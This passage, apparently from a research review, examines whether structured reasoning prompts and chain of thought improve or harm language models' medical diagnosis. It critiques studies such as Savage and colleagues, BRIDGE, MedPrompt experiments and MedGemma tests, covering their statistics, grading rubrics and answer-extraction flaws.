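Savage and colleagues took diagnostic questions from Steps 2 and 3 of the US medical licensing exam, leaving out Step 1 because it mostly tests memory. They removed the multiple-choice options so the model had to come up with the diagnosis itself. They developed the prompts on 95 questions and tested them on 518 others. They also tested GPT-4 on a harder set of 300 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), comparing only free chain of thought and the differential prompt.

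All five prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained the same two solved questions, one of them the case of breathlessness after hip surgery described earlier. They differed in the instruction and in how the solutions were written:

- The free prompt left the steps open.
- The differential prompt's solution names six conditions, then chooses fat embolism because of the petechiae.
- The intuitive prompt goes straight from a cluster of findings to the disease associated with them.
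- The analytic prompt explains the findings by mechanism, for instance the confusion by fat blocking small vessels in the brain.
- The Bayesian prompt starts from a probability and raises it with each finding.

The differential solution considers only one finding and gives no argument against any specific alternative diagnosis. Templates that require evidence for and against every condition are much more extensive, so the results may not apply to them.

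| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Difference from free (points) | GPT-4 | Difference from free (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free chain of thought | 46% | | 76% | |
| Intuitive | 48% | +1.7 (−2.5 to +5.9) | 77% | +0.8 (−3.6 to +5.2) |
| Analytic | 40% | −6.0 (−11 to −1.5) | 78% | +1.6 (−2.4 to +5.6) |
| Differential | 38% | −8.9 (−14 to −3.4) | 78% | +2.2 (−2.3 to +6.7) |
| Bayesian | 42% | −4.4 (−9.1 to +0.2) | 72% | −3.4 (−9.1 to +1.2) |

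The differential prompt clearly hurt GPT-3.5's performance. Savage and colleagues had tuned the prompts on that model, so a poor fit between prompt and model does not easily explain the result. During tuning, they noticed that GPT-3.5 did better when a prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps, and better with one reasoning strategy than with several combined. GPT-3.5's 38% with the differential prompt was still above the 31% it scored with direct answering, though the direct prompt had no worked examples.

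GPT-4's scores ranged from 72% to 78%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Because they made four comparisons per model, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. They seem to have widened the confidence intervals to match, since GPT-3.5's Bayesian result has a p-value of 0.02 and an interval that includes zero.

On the exam questions, the differential prompt's interval excludes a loss of more than 2.3 points but allows a gain of up to 6.7, so the study did not find a gain, but it did not rule one out. On the *NEJM* cases, GPT-4 scored 38% with free-form chain of thought and 34% with the differential prompt, a difference of −4.2 points (interval −11.4 to +2.1, p = 0.09). For GPT-4, the evidence that the template doesn't lower accuracy is good on exam questions but weak on hard cases, where a doctor would most want reasoning to check.

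### Why GPT-4 might not have gained

Savage and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that GPT-4 was already getting as many answers right as the vignettes allowed. That is possible for the exam questions but hard to believe for the *NEJM* cases, where it got more than 60% wrong. OpenAI's o3 has since solved nearly four in five difficult cases from the same journal, although it could request information as it went.

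GPT-4 may also reason so differently from a doctor that a doctor's methods don't help it. Accuracy figures alone can't test this explanation, which also assumes that these methods would have helped doctors on the same questions. The study didn't have doctors answer them.

The last possibility is that GPT-4 reached its diagnosis in some other way and then wrote it up in whatever format the prompt required. That would explain why the five formats scored so similarly. Of the possible explanations, it also most weakens the case for using templates to check the model's reasoning, because the doctor would be checking an account that played no part in the diagnosis.

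Checking a model's reasoning could still help catch wrong diagnoses, even if the flaws it finds did not cause them. To justify the wrong disease from findings that don't quite fit, a model may have to misstate a fact or make a weak inference. The usefulness of checking therefore depends less on where the text came from than on how often flaws accompany wrong answers and right ones, which can be counted.

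### Correct form with unsound content

The Bayesian prompt is a good place to see what a format does and does not secure, because its steps are numerical and anyone can check the arithmetic. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the finding is in patients with the disease, divided by how common it is in comparable patients without it. The probabilities in the hip surgery solution, quoted earlier, imply these ratios:

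| Finding | Probability of fat embolism | Implied likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petechiae | 0.05% → 5% | 105 |
| Confusion | 5% → 10% | 2.1 |
| Recent surgery | 10% → 60% | 13.5 |

A ratio of 105 is a strong claim, because it requires that fewer than 1% of comparable patients without fat embolism have petechiae, even if every patient with it does. That may be true, but the prompt cites no source. It is also unclear which patients the initial 0.05% describes. If they have just had surgery for a broken hip, that figure already accounts for the surgery, and the last step counts it a second time. The remaining 40 percentage points aren't assigned to any named disease, and the calculation leaves out a blood clot in the lungs, which also becomes more likely after surgery.

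The other solved question contains a plain mistake. A 55-year-old man has chest pain two months after a heart attack (myocardial infarction), and the correct diagnosis is Dressler syndrome, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The solution starts with a 0.01% probability of the syndrome. Widespread changes on the ECG raise it to 5%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 526, and a scratching heart sound raises it to 10%. The solution then states that, because of the recent heart attack, "the posterior probability of myocardial infarction is 55%". Taken literally, the calculation makes a heart attack the more likely diagnosis, but the next sentence diagnoses Dressler syndrome.

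This is presumably a slip, but it appears in both the preprint and the journal article, and both models received it with every Bayesian question. One can't attribute the Bayesian prompt's weak results to the slip, since that prompt also differed from the others in its instruction. But the solution has a prior, a series of updates, a posterior and a conclusion, all in the right order, so it shows that a text can have every part the format requires and still not support its conclusion.

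The models' own answers have the same weakness. On the histoplasmosis question, GPT-3.5 diagnosed blastomycosis, yet another fungal infection, and moved its probability from 1% to 5%, 30% and finally 60%. That is exactly where the fat embolism example ends. GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by these steps:

| GPT-4's reason | Probability of histoplasmosis | Implied likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
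| Fever, cough and chest discomfort | 10% → 20% | 2.3 |
| The patient's mother takes methotrexate | 20% → 25% | 1.3 |
| No improvement with the albuterol inhaler | 25% → 30% | 1.3 |
| Fungus in the lung sample | 30% → 80% or more | at least 9.3 |

The vignette mentions the inhaler only as the patient's asthma treatment, with nothing about whether it helped, so GPT-4 made up that finding. The mother's medicine for a lung disease is hardly a reason to suspect a fungal infection in her daughter. GPT-4 wrote that it "doesn't directly imply histoplasmosis" but raised the probability anyway.

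Without those two steps, the calculation would have ended at about 70% instead of 80%, and the diagnosis would not have changed. A doctor who rejected the answer because of the invented finding would have rejected a correct answer, and one who trusted it because the working looked rigorous would have been right by luck. Single examples can't show which mistake is more common.

### How much a flaw reveals

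Two physicians on Savage and colleagues' team read the first 100 rationales that GPT-4 wrote with the differential prompt and marked every false statement or faulty inference, without seeing the original question, the correct answer or the grade. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones.

At GPT-4's accuracy of 78% with that prompt, 22 of every 100 answers would be wrong. About 14 of those 22 would have a flawed rationale, and so would about 14 of the 78 right answers. About eight of the 72 answers without a flawed rationale would be wrong. A doctor who checked the rationale would therefore raise the estimated chance of error from 22% to about 50% after finding a flaw, or lower it to about 11% after finding none. Setting aside every answer with a flawed rationale would avoid nearly two-thirds of the errors, but would also discard as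 many right answers as wrong ones.

In Bayesian terms, a flaw has a likelihood ratio of 65/18, or 3.6, and this one at least comes from data. Its practical meaning depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with:

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Wrong when the rationale has a flaw | Wrong when it has none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (a hypothetical stronger model) | 16% | 2% |
| 22% (GPT-4, exam questions) | 50% | 11% |
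| 66% (GPT-4, *NEJM* cases) | 88% | 45% |

The table assumes that the rates of 65% and 18% hold everywhere, which nobody has shown. If they did, almost half of the answers with clean rationales on hard cases would still be wrong, so a clean rationale would offer little reassurance. With a very accurate model, most of the flaws doctors found would be in correct answers, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

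The 65% figure is imprecise because only about 20 of the 100 answers would have been wrong, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 82%. One of the reported numbers must also be mistaken. Savage and colleagues report an average of 0.11 inaccuracies per right answer, but if 18% of right answers had at least one, the average must be at least 0.18. If the 0.11 is correct, at most 11% of right answers had an inaccuracy, and an answer with an inaccuracy would be wrong at least 62% of the time.

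The result was also affected by hiding the question from the reviewers, which the researchers did to imitate a physician who judges a model's account of a case without having examined the patient. Such a reader can catch a false claim about a disease but cannot know that the patient never reported a failed inhaler. A doctor who had the vignette and enough time could catch more errors.

The lack of a comparison with free chain of thought is a bigger problem for the case for templates. All 100 rationales came from the differential prompt. Free chain of thought also gives a doctor something to check, and if flaws in free rationales predict errors equally well, the template adds nothing. The Valley fever answers suggest that it can add something, but they cover only one question and come from a 2022 model. A fair test would have the same reviewers mark free and templated rationales for the same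 cases.

### Grading the reasoning of newer models

Researchers now often score a model's written reasoning separately from its diagnosis. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), physicians graded the display of reasoning as its own task, and the paper reports that the model outperformed doctors. If a good reasoning score meant a good diagnosis, templates that elicit high-scoring reasoning would serve the purpose Savage and colleagues had in mind.

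The largest recent test, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models the notes, laboratory results and scans of 300 inpatients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. Each model gave a diagnosis, a differential and the clinical reasoning behind its diagnosis. Panels of two specialists had worked out their own diagnosis and reasoning for every case. A jury of three language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several scales, including one for the diagnosis and one for the reasoning.

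Across 3,033 answers, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical ordering, and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that diagnosis and reasoning are tightly connected in all ten models, and that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The reasoning scale measured how closely the model's causal explanation and key findings matched those of the expert panel. A model that diagnoses the wrong disease can hardly match the panel's reasons for the right one, so much of the correlation between the reasoning and diagnosis scores results from how the scale was designed. The same jurors also gave both scores. A companion paper, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), reports that the jurors were given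 the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer.

When the specialist panels scored the models' answers themselves, their scores for diagnosis, reasoning and patient safety also correlated with one another, at 0.68 to 0.77. But when a second panel rescored 30 of the answers, the two panels' reasoning scores correlated at 0.31, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.61. A panel's diagnosis score therefore apparently predicted its reasoning score better than another panel's reasoning score did.

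An example from Bassett and colleagues suggests how this can happen. A patient had a stroke, and the panel's reasoning relied on a CT scan that showed no bleeding. The model wrote that the CT images "would help rule out haemorrhage" and then diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, without reporting what the images showed. The panel gave the model's reasoning 5 out of 5. The diagnosis was right, and the gap in the argument is easy to miss for someone who already knows the scan result.

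Even with independent markers and a better scale, a high correlation would not show that the reasoning caused the diagnosis. The model might have reasoned its way to the answer, or it might equally have recognised the disease at once and then written the standard justification, which for a right diagnosis would be a good one. The difficulty of the case may also affect both the reasoning and the diagnosis. All three explanations would produce correlated scores. To separate them, researchers have to change the reasoning or the evidence and see whether the diagnosis changes, as tests of faithfulness do.

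A doctor who only wants a warning sign might not care about the cause, and 0.85 looks excellent for that purpose. But the jury had the right answer when it scored the reasoning, and a doctor consulting a model doesn't. The cruder check by Savage and colleagues is closer to the real situation because its reviewers had no answer key.

Reasoning scores look less informative when they depend on the quality of the text instead of its match to an expert's. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. The models had to request test results one at a time over three rounds. For the 17 models with a full visible chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the text using R-IDEA, a ten-point scale developed for doctors' admission notes. The scale awards up to four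 points for a summary that interprets the case and up to two each for the differential, the explanation and the consideration of alternatives. These categories are nearly the same as the headings of a typical template, although the models wrote without one.

The average score was 8.22, and 91% of the texts reached 6, the threshold for high-quality reasoning. Across all 32 models, fewer than half of the diagnoses were fully correct in either the first or the last round, and overall accuracy, which also covers differentials and treatment, averaged 56%. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, but this compares model averages and so isn't directly comparable with the 0.85 for individual answers. Since most texts reach the threshold, it can't screen out this many errors.

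Braitsch and colleagues trace much of the failure to information the models never requested. In the last round, the models obtained only 26% of the available results and often missed the genetic findings that determine the exact type of cancer. A model's reasoning can be sound even when it is based on too little information. The grader found specific reasoning errors in 8.8% of the texts, but it judged each text against the information the model had at the time, and the list of errors excluded missed findings and incomplete investigations. A specialist would probably notice that a genetic test was missing, but a less experienced doctor, who needs the help more, might not.

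The differential was the weakest part of the answer for all 32 models, scoring on average 23 points below the diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues warn that differentials are also the hardest part to mark objectively. If the weakness is real, the list a template shows the doctor is the least reliable part of the model's answer. In the Johannesburg study, too, the differential score was only weakly related to the diagnosis score, partly because the differential had to reflect what doctors knew at admission, before the test results.

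### What a better scale would measure

In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available rubrics (guides to what earns each mark) and found none that covers clinical reasoning as a whole. R-IDEA measures how well reasoning is written down. Its markers agreed well on doctors' notes, with a reliability of 0.84 out of 1, but its reliability on text from language models is not yet known. Other tests provide an answer key for the reasoning steps. One is MedThink-Bench, described in *Automating expert level medical reasoning evaluation*, which has 500 difficult questions with step-by-step rationales by experts. Markers can use such a key to detect a missing step, which a general scale for good writing may not reveal.

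The same three researchers, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), have since drafted their own scale in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. It scores seven areas from 1 to 5, including factual accuracy, safety, the reasoning process and the handling of uncertainty. A separate flag marks any safety-critical error, and high scores elsewhere cannot cancel it.

Several of its rules address the faults in the Bayesian examples. A plausible finding that is absent from the record counts as an unsupported claim, so GPT-4 would lose marks for the inhaler. To earn full marks for updating a diagnosis, a model must account for how common the disease is and how strong each new finding is, and must not count related findings twice. The fat embolism calculation looks like such updating but would probably not earn full marks, because it gives no grounds for the strength it assigns to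 any finding.

Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether two graders using their rubric would agree, or whether its scores predict anything useful. They limit the rubric to "expressed" reasoning, meaning what a reader can see in the response, because a convincing rationale may not reflect what produced the answer. Clinicians must decide which findings, alternatives and dangers matter in each case before using the rubric. That is feasible for a benchmark, but a doctor with a new patient has no such list and would have to notice omissions unaided.

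## The argument that required reasoning steps cost accuracy

A template that makes a diagnosis checkable is worth using only if it doesn't reduce accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by nearly nine points with the differential prompt, and some researchers argue that such losses are a general risk of making a model write out its reasoning.

Part of their case is that every required statement is a chance to go wrong. A template that asks for evidence for and against five conditions requires at least ten judgments before the diagnosis. Suppose each statement has a small probability e of containing an error that leads the model to the wrong disease, and that these errors are independent. The probability that n statements contain no such error is

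(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 2%, the chance that every statement is correct is 82% for ten statements and 55% for thirty. Direct answering avoids the risk of an error in the reasoning steps. With free chain of thought, the model can stop once it has enough to answer, but a template requires a minimum number of statements.

The formula is too pessimistic, because many errors don't affect the diagnosis and later text can correct earlier text. For instance, GPT-4 invented a finding about the inhaler but still diagnosed histoplasmosis. The argument still holds, however, if the steps introduce more wrong diagnoses than they correct.

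The other part of the argument is that a capable model may already have a better way to reach the answer. Training on medical text may teach it to go straight from a pattern of findings to a disease, and a template then makes the answer depend on a step the model does less well. The differential diagnosis is plausibly such a step, since it was the weakest part of the answer for all 32 models in the blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, suggest that explicit steps may override patterns a medical model has already learned. They cite earlier work in which step-by-step prompting reduced accuracy on tasks where deliberation also makes people do worse.

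### A fall in 82 of 95 models

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of asking models to reason through medical text. It is by a different group from the one behind *MedCaseReasoning*. The test covered 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations, which are often fragmentary and full of abbreviations.

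One prompt asked for only the answer, with no explanation. The other told the model to work "in a step-by-step fashion" and to give a detailed analysis before the result. That prompt did not specify the steps, so the experiment tests free chain of thought, not a template.

Scores fell for 82 of the 95 models when the prompt asked for steps, including the three best-known ones:

| Model | Direct answering | Step by step | Change in points |
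| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |

The changes were calculated from unrounded scores. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain the result. Wu and colleagues tried four other pairs of prompts on four of the models, and every model lost between 1.2 and 3.4 points with every pair, even when instructed to reason like a clinician.

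The overall score averages three measures, so these points are not percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. The measures are accuracy for tasks with fixed labels, an F1 score for extraction (which combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of right items found), and word overlap with a reference text for summaries and answers to questions. The tasks come from a benchmark that Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe in *BRIDGE*. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reports that *Nature Biomedical Engineering* has since published the benchmark and that the benchmark's public leaderboard now covers 107 models.

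Going by their names, about half a dozen of the benchmark's 87 tasks require a diagnosis. More than twenty involve extracting items such as drugs, symptoms or details that identify a patient, and a handful require a summary. Others involve assigning billing codes, predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Every task has equal weight, so diagnosis makes up only about 7% of the overall score. If reasoning had raised accuracy by ten points on the six diagnostic tasks, the overall score would have risen by 0.7 points, and losses on other tasks could easily have hidden that gain. The result is good evidence that asking for reasoning steps makes these models worse at processing clinical records in general, but weak evidence about diagnosis.

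Wu and colleagues also report that weaker models lose a larger share of their score, so in relative terms the problem appears to fade as models improve. The top fifth of models lost 5.8% of their score on average and the bottom fifth 9.9%. In points, however, the stronger models lost more, because their scores were much higher to begin with. The published table gives an average loss of about 2.4 points for the top fifth and 1.7 for the bottom fifth.

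*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, also describes the harm as worse in models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. It calls the typical failure a "hallucination chain", which is confident, coherent reasoning that ends in a false conclusion. But the only three models in the experiment that gained more than a point from the step-by-step prompt were versions of Qwen3 with four billion parameters or fewer.

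### Better at choosing tests, worse at listing diseases

In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) report a much smaller experiment that is closer to a doctor's work. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning to make the models comparable.

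Each case had up to five tasks, in a fixed order: the differential diagnosis, the immediate steps, the choice of tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. For each task, the model picked from a list of options, several of which could be correct. Before starting the next task, it received the correct answers to the earlier ones.

The researchers compared a plain prompt with MedPrompt, a method from 2023 that had raised scores on medical exams. MedPrompt combines three techniques. First, it gives the model solved cases similar to the current one (three in this study). Second, each solved case includes step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote earlier and now imitates. Third, it asks the same question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and combines the answers to cancel any preference for an option's position.

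GPT-4o improved from 30.8% to 50.7% at choosing tests but fell from 71.1% to 56.0% at differential diagnosis. The other two models, Llama and Gemini, also improved at choosing tests, by 17.9 and 13.5 points. Gemini got markedly worse at differential diagnosis, and Llama at treatment. A second version of MedPrompt, which picked the solved cases at random, gave similarly mixed results.

Structure also improved the choice of tests more than the diagnosis in MAI-DxO, Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that structure helps most when a model has no good strategy of its own, as in choosing tests, which all three models did worst with the plain prompt.

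The researchers left final diagnosis out of the comparison, so the experiment can't show how MedPrompt affects it. All three models were already nearly perfect at that task with the plain prompt, but their accuracy is less impressive because they had been given the correct differential and the test results by then.

Nor does the 15-point fall in the differential show that reasoning steps were responsible. MedPrompt changes three things at once, and either the solved cases or the method of combining answers could have done the damage. The score is also a measure of recall, meaning the share of the correct options that the model selected:

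recall = correct options selected / all correct options

A model that selects three of the five conditions that belong in the differential scores 60%, no matter how many wrong ones it also selects. A model may therefore score lower partly because it is more selective. The paper's supplement gives the share of selected options that were correct, but the headline figures don't include it.

The numbers of cases were also small. After the researchers set aside about 30% as a source of examples, roughly 25 remained for the differential diagnosis and 15 for the choice of tests. Few of the differences were statistically significant.

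The way they chose those examples may have biased the comparison against reasoning. They had each model reason through the cases step by step, then put the cases it solved into the pool of examples and the cases it failed into the test set. For example, if step-by-step reasoning and a plain prompt each solve 18 of 36 cases, independently of each other, moving 11 of the cases that reasoning solved into the pool leaves 25 for the test. Reasoning solves only 7 of those (28%), while the plain prompt still solves about half, so the test shows a gap of about 22 points between two equally accurate methods.

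The actual bias must be smaller than in this example, because MedPrompt involves more than a request for reasoning steps and the scoring gives partial credit. When a model solved too few cases, the researchers also filled the pool by giving the model the right answer and having it write the reasoning. The bias would then be weakest on the hardest tasks, which had few solved cases to remove. So the selection could have contributed to the pattern of gains on a hard task and losses on easier ones.

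### Right answers lost and wrong answers rescued

Sadanandan and Behzadan used far more questions, but their main comparison used only one model, the four-billion-parameter version of Google's medical model MedGemma. It answered 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which cover 21 subjects and include many simple recall questions, such as which cranial nerve is the longest. Its accuracy was 47.6% when answering directly and 41.9% when prompted to think step by step.

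The 5.7-point loss is the net result of many changes in both directions. Reasoning spoiled 750 answers that had been right and rescued 512 that had been wrong, or about three lost for every two gained. McNemar's test, which the radiology study also used, gives

(750 − 512)² / (750 + 512) = 56,644 / 1,262 = 44.9

which rules out chance as an explanation. It also shows how much an average can conceal. The step-by-step prompt changed whether the answer was right on 30% of the questions, and a method that could tell in advance which questions need reasoning would have gained a great deal.

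In one answer that went from right to wrong, about poisoning with an organophosphate (a type of pesticide), the model correctly identified the poison and named atropine as the antidote, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. In another, it identified colchicine as the treatment for acute gout, then discussed side effects and chose allopurinol, which the paper describes as contraindicated during an attack. Both fit the idea that a model can reach the right answer early and lose it by continuing to reason.

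The paper reports that the model answered 1,511 questions correctly with both prompts. Adding the 750 it got right only when answering directly makes 2,261, or 54% of the total, which contradicts the reported 47.6%. The net loss of 238 correct answers is the same either way, so the main finding still holds. In a separate experiment, shuffling the options cut the model's accuracy to 27.3%, barely above guessing. But when the researchers combined answers from four different orderings of 1,000 questions, the average accuracy of a single ordering was 45.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

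The loss also depends on the rest of the prompt. With three worked examples, reasoning was more accurate than direct answering (40.8% vs. 35.7%). In direct answering, the examples had led the model to choose option A for 76% of the questions, although A was correct for only 32%. Reasoning reduced this bias slightly. Both versions were less accurate than direct answering without examples, which scored 47.6%.

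The way the researchers collected answers raises a more serious doubt. They stopped every response after 256 tokens, or about 200 words, and a program took the first valid letter it found as the model's choice. Responses with no readable letter counted as wrong. These made up only 1.4% of responses with direct answering and 2.1% with reasoning, and Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that this 0.7-point difference can't explain the 5.7-point loss in accuracy.

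That is correct for unreadable answers, but a program can also misread an answer, and the answer in the paper's main example of harmful reasoning seems to have been misread. The question describes a six-month-old with a white, curd-like patch inside the cheek. The right answer is candidiasis (thrush), option D, which the model gave when it answered directly. When asked to reason, it took the options in order. It described tuberculosis, option A, as rare in children and had moved on to option B when it reached the token limit. The program recorded A, although the model had not chosen tuberculosis and had not yet considered thrush.

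Any response that discusses the options in order will start with A, so misreading should produce too many As. The share of recorded answers that were A rose from 45.9% with direct answering to 52.3% with reasoning. The paper prints three of the spoiled answers with their option letters, and all three were recorded as A. Misreading might also explain some of the responses that the researchers classed as self-contradictory, which made up about a quarter of the 200 failures they examined.

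If all the extra As came from misreading, and the model's other answers were as accurate and as tilted towards A as its direct answers, then the program misread about 12% of the responses. As a rough estimate, that accounts for 1.8 of the 5.7 points lost. If complete reasoning made the model less inclined to choose A, misreading must have been more common and would account for more of the loss. Truncation probably explains a substantial part of the loss, but it is unlikely to explain cases like the antidote. Rerunning the test with a higher token limit would be an easy way to find out how much of the loss truncation caused.

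### Four possible causes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these losses, each with different implications for templates. If errors build up as the text gets longer, a template should be short. If the reasoning strays from the patient's case, a template might even help by tying the reasoning to the findings. If long prompts distract the model, the template's instructions are the problem. If programs misread the model's answers, its diagnoses may not have got worse.

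**Compounding errors.** Wu and colleagues sorted four models' reasoning texts by length into ten equal groups and compared the two prompts on the same cases within each group. For GPT-4o, the relative loss of accuracy from reasoning grew from roughly 5% in the group with the shortest texts to 15% in the group with the longest. For MeLLaMA, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

Comparing the same cases removes some of the effect of difficulty, but the models still determined how much they wrote. A confusing record may lead a model both to write more and to reason badly. Researchers would have to set the length themselves to find out whether writing more lowers accuracy. The BRIDGE paper even found the opposite relationship across models. Among larger models released since January 2025, those that wrote more did better at classifying English texts.

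The full BRIDGE results contain a sharper test. Eight Qwen3 models can run either as reasoning models or with their trained reasoning switched off.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Reasoning off, direct prompt | Reasoning off, steps requested | Reasoning on, direct prompt | Reasoning on, steps requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 15.2 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 22.0 | 22.8 | 26.3 | 27.7 |
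| 4 billion | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14 billion | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30 billion | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32 billion | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the direct prompt, turning on trained reasoning raised all eight models' scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points. If extra sentences mainly added chances for error, the scores should have fallen. Reasoning on request must therefore be worse in some way than reasoning the model has learned to do.

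The last two columns support the idea that a capable model already has a better way to reach an answer. With trained reasoning on, a request for steps lowered the score of seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also lost 2.1 points. The loss therefore comes from asking for a second, visible account on top of the reasoning the model had already done, not from reasoning itself. A template makes the same request of a reasoning model. However, these results all use the same mixed score, in which diagnosis counts for little.

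**Drift from the case.** Reasoning may also go wrong by losing touch with the patient's record. Wu and colleagues used a program to list the medical concepts in each record and in the model's reasoning, and compared the two lists in two ways:

overlap = concepts in both / concepts in either

coverage = concepts in both / concepts in the record

If a record contains ten concepts and the reasoning mentions eight, six of which are in the record, the overlap is six of the twelve distinct concepts (50%) and the coverage is six of the record's ten (60%). On both measures, reasoning that stayed closer to the record was associated with higher scores and a smaller loss compared with direct answering.

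The correlation supports requiring a summary of the findings, as a typical template does, because the summary should raise coverage. A good differential diagnosis lowers the overlap, because it necessarily introduces diseases that the record doesn't mention. The correlation doesn't show whether that kind of departure from the record does any harm.

Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer also contained more numbers, units and abbreviations for test results, such as "plt" for platelet count, even after the researchers removed words that appeared in the record. Reasoning that ended in a right answer contained more names of diseases and treatments. Models may reason poorly about numbers and abbreviations, or records full of them may be harder.

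To see what kinds of error occurred, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 check the reasoning on three tasks, two of them diagnosis and one the prediction of death in hospital. The table gives the share of texts with each kind of error:

| Kind of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | MeLLaMA-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported or false claim | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Important fact left out | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
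| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged. This shows that o3 raised few false alarms, but not how many errors it missed. The expert also noticed models treating a condition from the patient's past as a current one. A summary heading with separate places for history and present illness might prevent this mistake.

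The error rates cover right and wrong answers together, so they don't show how often an error changed the result. They also fit poorly with the overall losses. GPT-4o made unsupported claims about a third as often as Qwen2.5-72B but lost more points from reasoning, 3.5 versus 2.8. This comparison is loose because the losses come from all 87 tasks and the error rates from only three, but it doesn't suggest that unsupported claims caused most of the losses. Nearly all of MeLLaMA's reasoning was incomplete, so its results provide little evidence about what happens when a model reasons at length.

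Chai and Zomorrodi suspect that the length of the prompt lowered accuracy. MedPrompt adds instructions and three solved cases, which may make the model rely less on the details of the current patient and more on patterns in the examples. They acknowledge that their experiment can't confirm this.

Results from BRIDGE count against prompt length as a general explanation for the loss of accuracy. Adding five randomly chosen worked examples lengthened the prompt but improved the scores of 91 of the 95 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5 points. MedGemma-4B, which lost 11.9 points on the entrance exams with three examples, gained 8.1 on BRIDGE with five. Examples are useful when the model has to learn the format of an extracted list. Multiple-choice questions have little format to learn, and the model may instead pick up a preference for a particular answer letter. The content of the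 added text seems to matter more than its length.

Many templates open by telling the model that it is an experienced doctor. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared five prompt styles on five models with two to seven billion parameters, and prompts that assigned the model a role lowered accuracy for every model on all three sets of clinical questions. The effect may not extend to larger models, since the most accurate arm in the radiology study described earlier still had such a role in its context. But a template's opening line can evidently affect accuracy separately from its reasoning steps.

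**Answer extraction.** The truncated MedGemma responses are an extreme case of a wider problem with invalid responses. In BRIDGE, a program reads the answer from a fixed format. If a response breaks the format, the program substitutes a random label on tasks with fixed labels and a blank on the others. The BRIDGE paper notes that several smaller and medical models often gave invalid responses. In their comparison of medical concepts, Wu and colleagues included only models that gave valid answers more than 90% of the time when reasoning, so some models presumably fell short. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 6.5 points when asked for steps, whether its trained reasoning was on or off. Its neighbours in the table lost far less, and a rise in invalid responses is one possible reason for the difference.

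Medical knowledge doesn't prevent this. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* also tested Meditron-7B, which was trained on medical text but not to follow instructions. The model failed almost completely on structured clinical questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much accuracy MedGemma can lose by writing its answer. They took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, out of four, without having it write anything. The small model scored 51.8% this way, 4.2 points better than when it wrote a single letter and nearly ten points better than when it reasoned. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% on a sample of 1,000 questions. For multiple-choice questions, this strongly supports the view that direct answers can be more accurate than reasoned ones. The method can't be used as it stands for an open diagnosis,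 which has no short list of letters to compare.

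## The argument that structure should be trained in

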